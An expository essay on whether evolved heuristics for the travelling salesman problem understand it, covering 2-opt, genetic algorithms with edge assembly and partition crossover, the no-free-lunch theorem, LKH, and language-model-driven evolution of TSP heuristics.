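# Whether evolved heuristics for the travelling salesman problem embody understanding of it

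## What is the travelling salesman problem, and what could be said to understand it?

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest tour of a given set of cities, where a tour is a closed route that visits every city once. A particular set of cities, with the distances between them, is called an instance. Mathematicians have worked on the problem since the 1930s, and it comes up wherever someone has to put stops in a good order, such as when planning delivery rounds, drilling circuit boards, or pointing a telescope at one star after another.

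One method people have tried on the problem is the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate answers, selects the better ones, and combines and alters them to make new ones. This search can produce a very good tour, or a program that finds very good tours, without anyone being able to explain why the result is good. Whether anything in this process understands the problem depends partly on what one means by understanding and partly on which thing one is asking about, so two people who disagree may have different things in mind.

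### Finding a short tour and proving that it is the shortest

If one of n cities is fixed as the start, the others can follow in (n − 1)! orders. Each tour appears twice among these, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 tours if distances are the same both ways. There are 181,440 tours of 10 cities and about 6 × 10^16 of 20. In 2025 William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues solved an instance whose stops are 81,998 bars in South Korea. The number of possible tours in that case is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, according to the university's *korea81998* page.

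A large number of possible routes does not by itself make a problem hard. The same page quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, which is true only if the laptop checks the tours one by one. The number of routes between two points on a road map also grows extremely fast as the map gets larger, yet a simple method finds the shortest one quickly, as Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle point out in *Introduction*, the draft first chapter of their textbook on stochastic local search.

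The TSP's NP-hardness is better evidence that it is difficult. Roughly, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" when given evidence for it, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no quick method, though nobody has proved it. The TSP stays NP-hard even in its Euclidean version, where the cities are points in the plane and the distances are straight lines. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as they grow, so many particular instances, some of them huge, may still be solvable.

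Checking the length of a tour only takes adding up n numbers, so a single tour under 1,000 kilometres is enough to prove that an instance has one. Proving that none exists means showing that every tour is at least that long, and nobody knows a form of evidence for this that stays short on every instance. Proving that a tour is optimal raises the same difficulty, because it means showing that no shorter tour exists.

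The Korean computation illustrates the difference. On 10 December 2024 Cook sent the table of walking times to Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University whose program LKH is the standard tool for finding good tours. Within an hour, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* page, Helsgaun had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, and the next day he had one of 15,386,177. Proving that the second tour was the best possible kept the team busy into 2025 and brought the total to about 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

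LKH is a heuristic, a method that usually gives good answers but does not guarantee the best ones. Concorde, the program the team used for the proof, is an exact solver, which means that when it finishes, its answer comes with a proof of optimality. The usual measure of a heuristic's result is the optimality gap, the percentage by which its tour is longer than the shortest one. Helsgaun's one-hour tour had a gap of about 0.09%, though nobody could have calculated that figure at the time because the optimal length was not yet known.

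An exact solver adds a lower bound on the length of any tour. The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* page explains the procedure for an earlier instance, 40,426 Japanese convenience stores. Concorde first gives every link between two stores a value between 0 and 1. The values at each store must sum to two, and the solver adds further rules that every real tour obeys. Because real tours are among the permitted assignments, the assignment with the lowest total travel time cannot take longer than the shortest tour. One such assignment took 35,574,287 seconds, when the best known tour took 35,578,434. In that assignment, the links between one group of stores and the rest summed to 2.8. A real tour must use an even number of these links, so the solver split the tours into those with at most two and those with at least four, and computed a new bound for each case. After that step,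 no tour could be shorter than 35,576,908 seconds. The run that closed the remaining gap went through 113,651 subproblems.

### Improving a tour by small changes

Most heuristics for the TSP do nothing so elaborate. One of the simplest starts from any tour and keeps making 2-opt moves: remove two edges of the tour and reconnect the two pieces the other way. Brodowsky and Hougardy (2020), in *The Approximation Ratio of the 2-Opt Heuristic for the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*, define the move exactly. Give the tour a direction and pick two of its edges, one running from a to b and the other from x to y. Replace them with an edge from a to x and an edge from b to y, and reverse the stretch between b and x. Writing c for the distance between two cities, the move shortens the tour whenever

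c(a,x) + c(b,y) < c(a,b) + c(x,y).

Four cities, labelled A, B, C and D in order, lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The tour A–C–B–D–A uses both diagonals, which cross, and has length 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Replacing the diagonals A–C and B–D with the sides A–B and C–D gives the tour A–B–C–D–A, which follows the outside of the square and has length 4. This single move removes the crossed tour's entire optimality gap of about 21%. The only other way to reconnect the corners, with A–D and C–B, repeats edges already in the tour and leaves two separate trips back and forth.

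Four cities allow only three tours, so on the square the method always finds the shortest one. On larger instances it usually stops at a local optimum, a tour that no single permitted change can shorten even though a shorter tour exists. Whether a tour is a local optimum depends on which changes are permitted. Exchanging three edges may shorten a tour that no 2-opt move can, and much of the skill in designing programs like LKH is in searching through larger exchanges without spending too long on each.

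### The genetic algorithm and the two things it can evolve

A genetic algorithm works on many candidates at once. In its plain form, with tours as the candidates, it runs like this:

1. Make a starting population of tours, usually at random.
2. Compute the length of each tour and turn it into a fitness score, so that shorter tours score higher.
3. Draw parents from the population by lottery, with better odds for higher scores.
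4. Apply crossover, which makes a new tour out of parts of two parents.
5. Apply mutation, a small random change, to some of the new tours.
6. Form the next population from the new tours, often keeping the best of the old ones, and go back to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of rounds or when a tour is good enough.

*Darwin's Dangerous Algorithm*, a chapter of an introductory computing textbook, works through these steps with six American airports. A tour that goes from Boston to Providence, Baltimore, San Francisco, Chicago and Dallas and back to Boston has length 6,969. A mutation that swaps San Francisco and Chicago shortens it to 5,852. Another tour, of length 6,379, takes a wasteful route on the east coast but a good one in the west. Cutting this tour and the mutated one in the middle and exchanging the halves produces two new tours. One has length 6,408, worse than either parent, and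 the other has length 5,648, better than both. The chapter then scores each of the five tours by how much shorter it is than the longest. In the lottery for the next round, the tour of 5,648 has about a 37% chance of being picked at each draw, and the original tour has no chance.

The loop uses only lengths, scores and random draws. It never records that the good child combines a sensible east-coast route with a sensible west-coast route. A person looking at the map adds that description afterwards.

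The candidates can also be programs that each take in any instance and produce a tour. The search then scores a program by running it on a set of sample instances and measuring the tours it produces. Programmers call both processes evolution, but they produce different kinds of solution. In *Introduction*, Hoos and Stützle distinguish the solution of an instance, which is a tour, from the solution of the problem, which is a method that finds a tour for any instance it receives. Evolving a program yields an evolved heuristic, which can be used on new instances for years after the evolution stops, while an evolved tour answers only one instance. A genetic algorithm for tours is also a heuristic for the TSP, but a person wrote it and only the tour evolved.

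### What might do the understanding

This leaves four candidates for understanding: the tour, the heuristic, the search procedure, and the search together with whoever or whatever designed its parts.

The tour is the least promising candidate for understanding the problem. It is a list of cities in order, and if a road closes and the distances change, nothing in the list helps decide what to do. A heuristic is a better candidate because someone can run it again on the new distances and get a new tour. At least something in it therefore fits the problem in general and not just one case. How much does, and of what kind, depends on what the program contains.

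The search procedure has produced everything else, but the loop described above contains almost nothing about cities and distances, which is a reason to doubt that it deserves credit for whatever insight the results seem to show. With a different encoding and a different score, it schedules trains or designs circuits. Only the material that someone put in beforehand ties it to the TSP, and *Darwin's Dangerous Algorithm* acknowledges that the programmer has to supply the most important pieces. In the airport example, mutation swaps two adjacent cities in the list. The chapter explains that a mutation free to replace any airport code with any other might produce a route that visits one city twice. Crossover needs similar care. Exchanging halves works in the example because both parents happen to have the same three airports in their first half. In general, as Hoos and Stützle note in their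 next chapter, *SLS Algorithms*, cutting and swapping lists of cities gives lists that are not tours, and designers either repair them or build crossover operators specially for tours.

Somebody who knew what a tour is made the design choices in a genetic algorithm for the TSP, so some of any understanding involved may belong to the designer rather than to the evolutionary loop or its output. In some recent systems a language model writes the candidate programs, so the designer need not be a person. Someone who holds that "the system" understands the TSP should say whether the system includes its designer, because the claim is much easier to defend if it does.

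### Knowing how and knowing why

Knowing how to solve a problem means being able to get good answers to it, which is different from knowing why a solution works. Someone who knows why can say what makes the answers good, and so has some idea of when they would stop being good. People often have both kinds of knowledge, which makes them easy to confuse, but the 2-opt method shows that they can occur separately.

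Anyone who can compare two sums can carry out this move. A natural first explanation of why it works is that it removes crossings, and for a single crossing that explanation is complete. Suppose the edges a–b and x–y cross at a point p, which divides them into four pieces. The new edge a–x is shorter than the path from a to x through p, and the new edge b–y is shorter than the path from b to y through p. Together, those two paths use exactly the four pieces, so the new edges are shorter in total than the old ones. Uncrossing therefore always shortens a tour in the plane, including the square (leaving aside points that lie on one line).

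Removing crossings is part of what 2-opt does, but it is evidently not the main reason the finished tours are good. Manthey and van Rhijn (2023), in *Approximation Ineffectiveness of a Tour-Untangling Heuristic*, studied a variant of 2-opt that makes a move only if it removes a crossing. They placed half the cities in a tight row near one corner of a square and the other half near the opposite corner, and drew a tour that zigzags between the two groups without crossing itself. Almost any other tour would be shorter, and with 100 cities the zigzag can be nearly 50 times as long as the shortest tour. The variant cannot improve it because there is no crossing to remove. Ordinary 2-opt would immediately shorten it by replacing two long edges with two short ones, one inside each group. 2-opt also does well on instances whose distances do not come from a map, where "crossing" has no meaning.

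In the same paper, Manthey and van Rhijn also proved that, for cities scattered at random, the worst crossing-free tour is on average longer than the best tour by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √n. In their experiments, however, the tours that the variant reached seemed to stay within a constant factor of the best. They take this as a sign that standard proof techniques are not enough to explain how well the rule performs in practice. People invented this rule and can state it in one line, yet researchers who use it and prove theorems about it still don't fully know why it works as well as it does. Incomplete understanding is therefore not unique to evolved methods, although they may be understood even less well.

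It is easier to list what people don't know about neural networks that learn to build tours. Some of these networks are very accurate. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, cite one with an optimality gap of 1.4% on random instances of 50 cities. They still describe such networks as black boxes, because users cannot tell which geometric patterns the network represents, why it picks a given city next, or when it might fail on instances unlike those in its training. A low optimality gap does not settle the last of these, which is a what-if question, meaning one about how the result would change if the problem or the system were different.

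If understanding a problem means reliably getting good answers to it, then 2-opt understands the TSP, and so does any decent genetic algorithm. If it means being able to state the reasons for an answer, then no program that only outputs tours understands anything, however short the tours are. Both definitions are coherent, but adopting either would leave most of what people want to know unanswered. Someone who wonders whether an evolved heuristic understands the problem probably wants to know whether it will still work on a map unlike the ones it evolved on, or whether a person could learn something from it about short tours in general. Those questions have answers however we define the word, and the answers may differ, since a heuristic might work on every new map without people learning anything from it. A proposed definition has to be judged by how well it sorts such cases, which takes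 argument and a close look at what the programs do.

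## What does a genetic algorithm exploit when it finds good tours?

Suppose a genetic algorithm stores two tours of five cities as the lists 1 2 3 4 5 and 3 5 1 2 4. Crossover cuts both lists after the second place and joins the front of the first to the back of the second. The result, 1 2 1 2 4, visits cities 1 and 2 twice and never reaches 3 or 5, so whoever writes the operator has to build in the rule that a tour visits each city exactly once.

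The two parents are also more alike than their lists suggest. No city is in the same position in both lists, yet the tours share three of their five edges: 1–2, 3–4 and 5–1. The first tour's other edges are 2–3 and 4–5, and the second's are 2–4 and 3–5, so a single 2-opt move turns one tour into the other. A tour's length is the sum of its edge lengths, and a city's position in the list adds nothing to it, so a child should inherit edges if it is to inherit what made its parents short. The strongest crossover operators for the TSP all pass on edges, and two of them show how much a designer can build on that observation.

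### Edge assembly crossover

Yuichi Nagata and Shigenobu Kobayashi introduced edge assembly crossover (EAX) in 1997, and researchers now use the name for the whole genetic algorithm built around it. Heins, Whitley and Kerschke (2025), in *To Repair or Not to Repair?*, describe how it makes a child from parents A and B:

1. Lay the two tours on top of each other, so that one graph contains the edges of both.
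2. From some city, follow an edge of A, then an edge of B, then an edge of A again, choosing at random wherever there is a choice, until the path closes. The closed path is an AB-cycle. Carry on with the remaining edges to find more.
3. Pick one or more AB-cycles. Delete their A-edges from tour A and insert their B-edges instead.
4. If the result has fallen apart into several closed loops, or subtours, join them. Starting with the smallest, delete one edge from it and one from another subtour, and add two edges that link the two. Choose these four edges to make the result as short as possible, looking only near the ten nearest neighbours of each city in the small subtour. Repeat until one tour is left.

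Step 3 works because of the alternation in step 2. Every city on the cycle loses as many edges as it gains, so every city still has two edges afterwards. The only possible failure is that the tour splits into separate loops.

A six-city example shows both outcomes. Let A be the tour 1–2–3–4–5–6–1 and B the tour 1–3–2–4–6–5–1. One AB-cycle is 1–2–4–3–1, which takes 1–2 and 4–3 from A and 2–4 and 3–1 from B. Exchanging those edges in A gives 1–3–2–4–5–6–1, which is a tour. But the random path could instead have produced the AB-cycle 1–6–4–3–1, and exchanging its edges in A leaves two triangles, 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. Step 4 might then join them by deleting 2–3 and 5–6 and adding 2–5 and 3–6. Neither parent had either of the added edges, so the repair can introduce edges that are not in the population.

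The full algorithm, which Nagata and Kobayashi describe in *A Powerful Genetic Algorithm Using Edge Assembly Crossover*, starts with random tours improved by 2-opt. In its first stage it applies one AB-cycle at a time, so each child keeps most of parent A. In its second stage it looks for a combination of AB-cycles that exchanges a larger stretch while creating few subtours. Its rule for choosing among the children is unusual. According to Wigney, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from Multi-tasking the EAX Algorithm for the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, the algorithm ranks children by how much they shorten the population's average tour per unit of variety lost. Always choosing the shortest child would soon fill the population with near copies of one tour.

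People knew that EAX worked long before they had looked closely at its parts. Heins and colleagues ran it on 10,000 instances of 500 to 2,000 cities and sorted the AB-cycles of the first stage by type. For each type, they counted how many edges of the optimal tour the child gained and lost. Cycles that immediately gave a whole tour generally gained the most. One of the most common types, which splits the tour in two, was among the least likely to produce a child that the algorithm kept. Heins and colleagues then built a version that uses only the types that gain more optimal edges than they lose. On 500-city instances that earlier researchers had evolved to be hard for EAX, the new version needed less than half the time on average. On most other instances it did about as well as the original, though it may have been slightly worse on the larger ones evolved to be easy for EAX.

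### Partition crossover

Darrell Whitley and his colleagues at Colorado State University wanted a crossover that never needs repair, so partition crossover exchanges edges only where the result is certain to be a tour. Hains (2011), in *Generalized Partition Crossover for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, works through a case with 15 cities, labelled a to o. Both parents start at a, later pass through l, k and j, and finish with g, f, e, d, c and b before returning to a. They differ only between a and l, where the first parent goes o, n, m and the second goes m, o, n, and between j and g, where the first goes h, i and the second goes i, h.

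In general the operator works as follows. It takes the union of the two tours and looks for regions that only two edges connect to the rest. Each parent must enter such a region by one of these edges, visit every city inside, and leave by the other. The inside of one parent's route can therefore replace the inside of the other's without breaking the tour, whatever happens in the other regions. If the parents' routes through region i have lengths Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and the edges outside the regions have total length C, the child's length is

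C + min(A₁, B₁) + min(A₂, B₂) + … + min(Aₖ, Bₖ).

In the 15-city case, suppose the first parent's route is 3 km shorter than the second's between a and l but 2 km longer between j and g. The child takes the shorter route in each place, so it is 2 km shorter than the first parent and 3 km shorter than the second.

With k regions there are 2ᵏ ways to mix the two parents, but k comparisons are enough to find the best of them, because the total length is a sum of terms that do not affect one another, and minimizing each term minimizes the sum. Whitley (2021), in *Next Generation Genetic Algorithms*, illustrates this with four regions, which give the best of 16 tours. *Generalizing and Unifying Gray-box Combinatorial Optimization Operators* (2024) proves the same result for a wider family of problems. Varadarajan and Whitley (2026), in *Fine-Grain GPU Parallelization of the Generalized Partition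 Crossover*, found the regions for two tours of 2 million cities in 6.6 seconds on a graphics processor.

Given the same parents, this operator always returns the same child, and it is in effect provable that no other mixture of these regions would be shorter. The operator is therefore much better explained than the crossover in most genetic algorithms. It is also limited, because the child contains only edges that one of its parents had. If the union of the parents has no suitable region, the children are copies of the parents.

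### The big valley

Inheriting edges helps only if good tours share edges. In *A New Adaptive Multi-Start Technique for Combinatorial Global Optimizations*, Boese, Kahng and Muddu tested whether they do. They placed 100 cities at random in a square and ran 2-opt from 2,500 random tours, which produced 2,500 distinct local optima.

The distance between two tours can be measured as the number of cities minus the number of edges the tours share, so two tours of 100 cities with 60 edges in common are at distance 40. Turning one tour into the other provably takes at least half that many 2-opt moves and at most that many, so this distance is a reasonable measure of how far apart the tours are for a 2-opt search.

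Two random tours share about two of their 100 edges on average. The local optima were much more alike, and every one of them shared at least 52 edges with the best. By Boese and colleagues' count, less than 1/10⁶⁰ of all tours are that close to it. Shorter local optima also tended to be closer to the best one, which was the most central of all. Boese and colleagues called this arrangement a "big valley", and a 500-city instance gave similar plots.

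The 2,500 descents ran independently, so the similarities between their tours must come from the instance and the moves. For example, if two cities sit by themselves in a corner of the map, nearly every decent tour will join them. A search can compare several decent tours to identify the edges that recur, then concentrate on the rest.

A search need not be a genetic algorithm to exploit the big valley. Boese and colleagues built new starting tours from the best local optima found so far, ran 2-opt from them, and got large speed-ups over random restarts. They pointed out that their method does not depend on any analogy with evolution.

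The evidence is strong but limited to individual random instances, and it relies on distance from the best tour found, which may not be optimal. It also concerns the local optima of 2-opt, which are usually several per cent longer than the optimal tour. Modern solvers mostly search among tours much closer to the optimum, where the pattern is different.

### Funnels near the bottom

Hains studied this region with Chained Lin–Kernighan, a method that applies a stronger local search than 2-opt and, each time it gets stuck, replaces four edges at random and searches again. He found that the single valley breaks up near the optimum into several clusters of tours, which he called funnels. Some tours outside the optimal tour's funnel were within 0.01% of the optimal length but differed from the optimal tour in more than a quarter of their edges, which would be more than 250 edges on a 1,000-city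 instance.

Chained Lin–Kernighan rarely escapes from the wrong funnel. Changing four edges alters the tour only slightly, and the local search then usually returns it to the same funnel. The tour's length does not reveal the problem, because a tour at the bottom of the wrong funnel is still excellent by any ordinary standard.

Partition crossover can jump between funnels. Parents from two funnels differ in many regions, and choosing the better route in each region can produce a child in a third funnel. Hains found that when both parents are local optima, the child very likely is too, so the search can reach the new funnel without passing through a series of worse tours. He called this tunnelling, and it partly explains why his genetic algorithm found optimal tours more often than Chained Lin–Kernighan did with the same amount of local search.

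The genetic algorithm still missed the optimum on some runs. In a large share of trials, every edge of the optimal tour was somewhere in the population after a few rounds, but partition crossover could not combine them because the parents did not divide in the right places.

EAX is less strict. It makes exchanges that break the tour and then repairs it, so it can combine parents that have no clean division between them. Its selection rule probably helps too, since a population that loses variety slowly is more likely to keep tours from several funnels until late in the run. This is a plausible explanation of how EAX handles funnels, but Hains's experiments tested partition crossover, not EAX.

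### What the no-free-lunch theorem does and does not rule out

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, shows why people were wrong to recommend genetic algorithms as methods that need no prior knowledge of the problem. Culberson's *On the Futility of Blind Search* gives a version with a very short proof.

Take all functions that assign to each binary string of length n a value from some fixed finite set. An algorithm searches blindly if it can only submit a string and receive its value. Measure its performance in any way that depends only on the values it has seen after a given number of different strings. Then for any two blind algorithms A and B,

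average performance of A over all the functions = average performance of B over all the functions,

where every function counts equally.

In his proof, Culberson imagines an adversary inside the black box. Each time the algorithm submits a string, the adversary returns a random value, or repeats its earlier value if the string has come up before. By the end, the adversary has in effect drawn a function at random from the whole set. Because the values did not depend on which strings the algorithm chose, no way of choosing could have done better than another.

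So on average a genetic algorithm does no better than trying the strings in random order. If it does better on some class of functions, it does worse on the rest. Culberson argues that when every n-bit string has a different value, an algorithm can find the best string within t evaluations on at most a fraction t/2ⁿ of the functions. With 100-bit strings and a million evaluations, that is less than one function in 10²⁴.

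This doesn't make all methods equal on the TSP, because tour lengths are far from arbitrary. For 20 cities, 190 distances determine the lengths of all 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. A tour one 2-opt move away from a good one shares all but two of its edges, so it is more likely to be good than a tour picked at random. If tour lengths were arbitrary, it would be no more likely to be good than any other. The theorem averages over a set of functions, of which only a vanishingly small fraction have this kind of structure.

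The good solvers use information about the problem to guide their search. EAX uses the distances between neighbouring cities when it repairs a tour, which a blind search could not do. A fast version of 2-opt computes only the change in tour length from the four edges involved and considers only moves between near neighbours. Whitley stresses on his slide that this is not black box.

The theorem does rule out explaining a good tour by saying that evolution found it. Selection and recombination would have operated in the same way on a problem where they were useless. An explanation has to identify some regularity in the problem and show that the operators fit it. Culberson raises this objection to the schema theorem, long the standard account of why genetic algorithms work. Roughly, the schema theorem shows that if strings with a certain pattern score above average, selection makes the pattern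 more common, after allowing for the damage that crossover and mutation do. Culberson notes that an equally valid theorem holds for any other way of grouping the strings. For example, "contains the edge 3–4" and "has city 3 in first place" both define groups of tours, and the mathematics of selection applies to both. Only a fact about the TSP can show that the first grouping is useful and the second is not.

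Culberson also argues that the no-free-lunch theorem restricts evolutionary algorithms much less than the usual conjectures of complexity theory do. A designer can escape the theorem by building knowledge of the problem into the algorithm. But if the standard conjecture about NP-hard problems is true, no quick method solves every instance of the TSP, even if the designer knows everything about the problem and the program has the whole table of distances.

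### The Lin–Kernighan–Helsgaun solver, and which method is ahead

The Lin–Kernighan–Helsgaun solver (LKH), the program that found the Korean tour, gets tours of similar quality to EAX's mainly by improving one tour at a time, so EAX's success doesn't by itself show that evolution is what makes it good.

Its core is a method that Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published in 1973. Unlike 2-opt, which always exchanges two edges, their search does not fix the number in advance. It deletes an edge, adds a promising new one, deletes another to make room, and continues as long as the running total still shows a gain.

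Helsgaun's main addition was a good way to identify promising edges. He used a 1-tree, which is a tree connecting all cities but one, plus two edges from the remaining city. Every tour is a 1-tree, so the shortest 1-tree is never longer than the shortest tour, and it is easy to compute. For each possible edge, LKH calculates how much longer the shortest 1-tree would be if it had to contain that edge. By default, it then considers only the five edges at each city that add the least length. With 100,000 cities, this cuts about 5 billion possible edges to at most 500,000.

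That list of five is compact knowledge about the TSP, supplied by Helsgaun. It isn't perfect. *Bandit based Dynamic Candidate Edge Selection in Solving Traveling Salesman Problems* (2025) describes a version that starts with seven candidates per city and learns during the run which five to use. It did significantly better than LKH across instances of various sizes. Another modified version, in *Multi-armed Bandit and Backbone boost Lin-Kernighan-Helsgaun Algorithm for the Traveling Salesman Problems* (2025), beat LKH on instances of 33,810 and 85,900 cities. Both comparisons were with LKH, so they provide little evidence about EAX.

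Specialists disagree on which of the two solvers is better overall. Heins and colleagues call EAX the single best TSP heuristic. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) gives that place to LKH-style local search. Wigney and colleagues think that EAX is stronger on large instances, but that LKH is competitive and sometimes better on those with fewer than about 100,000 cities.

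Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of instances, and even instances of the same size can give different results. In *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025), LKH succeeded in all 30 runs on one random instance of 500 cities and in only 4 of 30 on another, while EAX showed the opposite pattern. The paper tries to explain this by examining how the good tours of each instance are arranged. Running time also matters. Honda, Nagata and Ono reported that a single run of EAX with its default settings took about ten days on 120,000 cities, which is one reason they wanted a parallel version.

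Genetic algorithms and local search both hold records on large instances. University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances*, last updated in July 2022, lists two national maps whose optimal tours were still unknown, with 33,708 and 71,009 cities. Nagata held the best tour for both. According to the University of Waterloo, Helsgaun found the Korean tour of 81,998 stops by merging 47 tours from LKH, a local search program, so the final step there also combined good parts of several tours.

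The largest example is a map of 1,904,711 places around the world. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives the best known length as 7,515,755,912 metres, which Nagata reached on 17 October 2025 by adding Helsgaun's record tour from 2021 to his own population and letting EAX continue. The improvement was 44 metres. Concorde's lower bound shows that the tour is at most about 0.047% longer than the optimal one, but the exact difference is unknown.

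On the largest instances, the best results of 2025 came from combining the two approaches. EAX probably performs better on them given plenty of computing time, but a record that starts from the other approach's tour is poor evidence for ranking the two.

### What the designer knew and what the population found out

LKH and EAX show fairly precisely where a good solver's knowledge comes from. The designer of EAX knew that a tour's quality depends on its edges, that swapping edges along alternating cycles leaves two edges at every city, and that cities in a short tour are mostly joined to near neighbours. They also knew that a population loses variety too quickly if nothing prevents it. All of this knowledge is in the program before it receives any cities, and it applies to the TSP in general.

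The designer knew nothing about the particular map. That information comes from the population, and for a large map nobody could have put it in by hand. EAX keeps a table of how many tours in the population currently use each edge. Wigney and colleagues describe how the algorithm uses this table to measure variety, and so to decide which children to keep. As the run goes on, some edges spread to every tour and others die out. Once nearly all the tours share an edge, the search has in practice stopped trying alternatives to it.

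A genetic algorithm exploits real information about the instance, and one can test how far that information applies to other instances. Wigney and colleagues ran EAX on several instances at once, numbering the cities so that those with the same number were in roughly similar places on each map. When they copied the best tours for one map into the population of another, the results were negative. They cite earlier work in which tours carried over to a new instance were on average 1.6 times longer than the best tours for it, even with the best possible matching of cities. They also kept a separate table of edges for each map because they considered the edge frequencies too specific to that map's geometry to share.

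One of their experiments suggests otherwise. They let tours from one map serve as parents for tours of another, and reduced each map's share of the population to keep the total computation fair. The early part of the search then needed 60 to 90% less computation to find tours of equal or better quality. With two maps of 1,000 cities, the tours were 0.2 to 0.4% shorter than those of ordinary EAX after it had run for 50 rounds.

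Wigney and colleagues attribute the gain to greater variety, and its appearance early in the search fits that explanation. A partner from a similar map introduces new edges, many of which are fairly short because the cities are in similar places. The transfer therefore seems closer to a supply of reasonable edges to try than to knowledge of how to solve the TSP.

When the run ends, the program normally keeps the best tour and discards the population and its table of edges, even though these could sometimes still be useful. Hains suggested giving the population's edges to an exact solver, which could then search far fewer possibilities for the optimal tour. That would help only with the same map. The run doesn't change the program, which starts again from random tours on the next map.

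Any general knowledge about the TSP gained from one run to the next accumulates outside the algorithm. Heins and colleagues studied thousands of runs and concluded that, on their instances, EAX works better with 20 children per pair of parents than with its default of 30. People drew that conclusion and can build it into the next version of the program. The search itself could keep such general improvements only if it evolved the program rather than the tour.

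## What is in the heuristics that evolutionary search writes as programs?

An evolved program can run on any map, so any general knowledge of the TSP it contains can be reused after the search ends. Researchers first decide which part of the solver the search may change. A common choice is the function that picks the next city from those unvisited, given the current city and the table of distances. A human-written loop calls this function until no city is left, so even a bad function produces a tour. The search then evolves programs in the same way that a genetic algorithm evolves tours, starting from programs that may be as crude as picking a city at random. It scores each program by the average length of its tours on a fixed set of training instances, where lower is better, and discards programs that crash or run too long. At the end, the researchers test the best program on instances that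 the search never used.

Crossover can exchange pieces of code between programs. Suppose each program is a formula, and the tour goes next to the city x with the lowest value. One parent is d(c,x) − 0.2·d(x,s), the distance from the current city c to x minus a fifth of the distance from x to the starting city s. It favours cities far from the start and leaves the near ones for the way home. The other parent is d(c,x) + m(x), where m(x) is the average distance from x to the cities still unvisited. Crossover might replace d(x,s) in the first formula with m(x), which gives d(c,x) − 0.2·m(x). The child favours remote cities, so the tour tends to visit them while it is nearby. The choice of which pieces to exchange doesn't depend on that effect, and the search keeps the child only if its tours are short.

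A language model can also do the rewriting, given the parents' code and a request for a new version. *VRPAgent* (Hottung, Berto and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to take most of its ideas from the better parent and a set percentage from the worse one, and a split of 80 to 20 worked best. For mutation, it asks the model to remove a mechanism, add one, change the numerical settings, or make the code faster.

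### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

Researchers were evolving heuristics long before language models could write code. In 2006, Burke, Hyde and Kendall used genetic programming, which creates new programs by exchanging and altering pieces of existing ones, to find rules for packing items into bins. Such methods need someone to fix the building blocks and syntax in advance. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* that this limits how thoroughly the search can redesign an algorithm.

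Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2024, used a language model to rewrite programs, still within an evolutionary loop. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) followed the same year and used four kinds of request to the model. ReEvo added a step in which the model reviews earlier programs and writes advice for the next ones. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind presented in 2025, uses several language models and can revise larger programs.

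### Programs that build a tour city by city

These frameworks had become so complicated that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *SimpleEvol* whether the added complexity helped. Their framework keeps no population. The model proposes one program, receives its score, running time and any error messages, and then proposes another. It periodically condenses the history into short notes, which stay in the prompt with the best program so far.

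Zhu and colleagues used five frameworks with ten language models to write the function that picks the next city. Each run could produce up to 820 programs, and they averaged the results of three runs. They tested the best programs on random maps of 50, 100 and 200 cities and measured the gap in length between the resulting tours and those from LKH-3, a later version of Helsgaun's solver. The table gives the average gap over the three sizes.

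| Framework | Average over ten models | With GPT-5-mini, the best model | With the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 12.6% | 6.9% | 15.0% |
| FunSearch | 12.8% | 7.7% | 14.6% |
| MCTS-AHD (a tree search) | 13.6% | 9.8% | 17.6% |
| EoH | 14.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |
| ReEvo | 14.5% | 10.1% | 19.8% |

SimpleEvol also had the best average gap on TSPLIB, the standard collection of TSP instances. But the best of these programs are far behind the best solvers, whose tours can be within a tenth of a per cent of the optimum. Even plain 2-opt would probably beat many of the programs in the table.

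The main reason is that a program of this kind can't undo a choice. Late in the tour it has to visit the cities it skipped, however far away they are, and no later step removes the long edges this creates. With GPT-5-mini, SimpleEvol's gap grew from 4.8% on 50 cities to 6.5% on 100 and 9.5% on 200. The study compared ways of using a language model, and LKH-3, which can revise its choices, served only as the reference. The strongest of the ten models is a small one from 2025, so newer models might narrow the gap, but they would still be writing rules that never revise a tour.

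### Evolving the parts of a stronger search

The same technique gives much better tours when the evolved code sits inside a search that revises its answers. Yu and colleagues started from adaptive large neighbourhood search, which repeatedly removes some cities from a tour and puts them back elsewhere. It chooses among several ways of removing and reinserting cities, favouring those that have worked well. They divided the method into seven parts, including the removal and reinsertion operators, the rule for accepting a worse tour, and the rule for how many cities to remove. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash in the main experiments, then revised each part over 300 generations, starting from textbook versions.

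On large TSPLIB instances not used in the search, the average gap after 60 seconds was 10.4% for the hand-built version and 2.7% for the default evolved version. On small and medium held-out instances, the gap was 6.1% for the hand-built version and 1.1% for the evolved one.

Much of this gain comes from speed. The hand-built version removes half of the cities at every step, so on the large instances it completed only about 14 steps in a minute, while the evolved version completed about 300. The evolved version also makes better use of each step. After 1,000 steps, its gap was 1.8%, compared with 4.2% for the hand-built version. Yu and colleagues tuned the hand-built version for 1,000 steps, so the 60-second test puts it at a disadvantage. They compared their solvers with other learned or evolved methods but not with EAX or LKH, whose gaps are much smaller.

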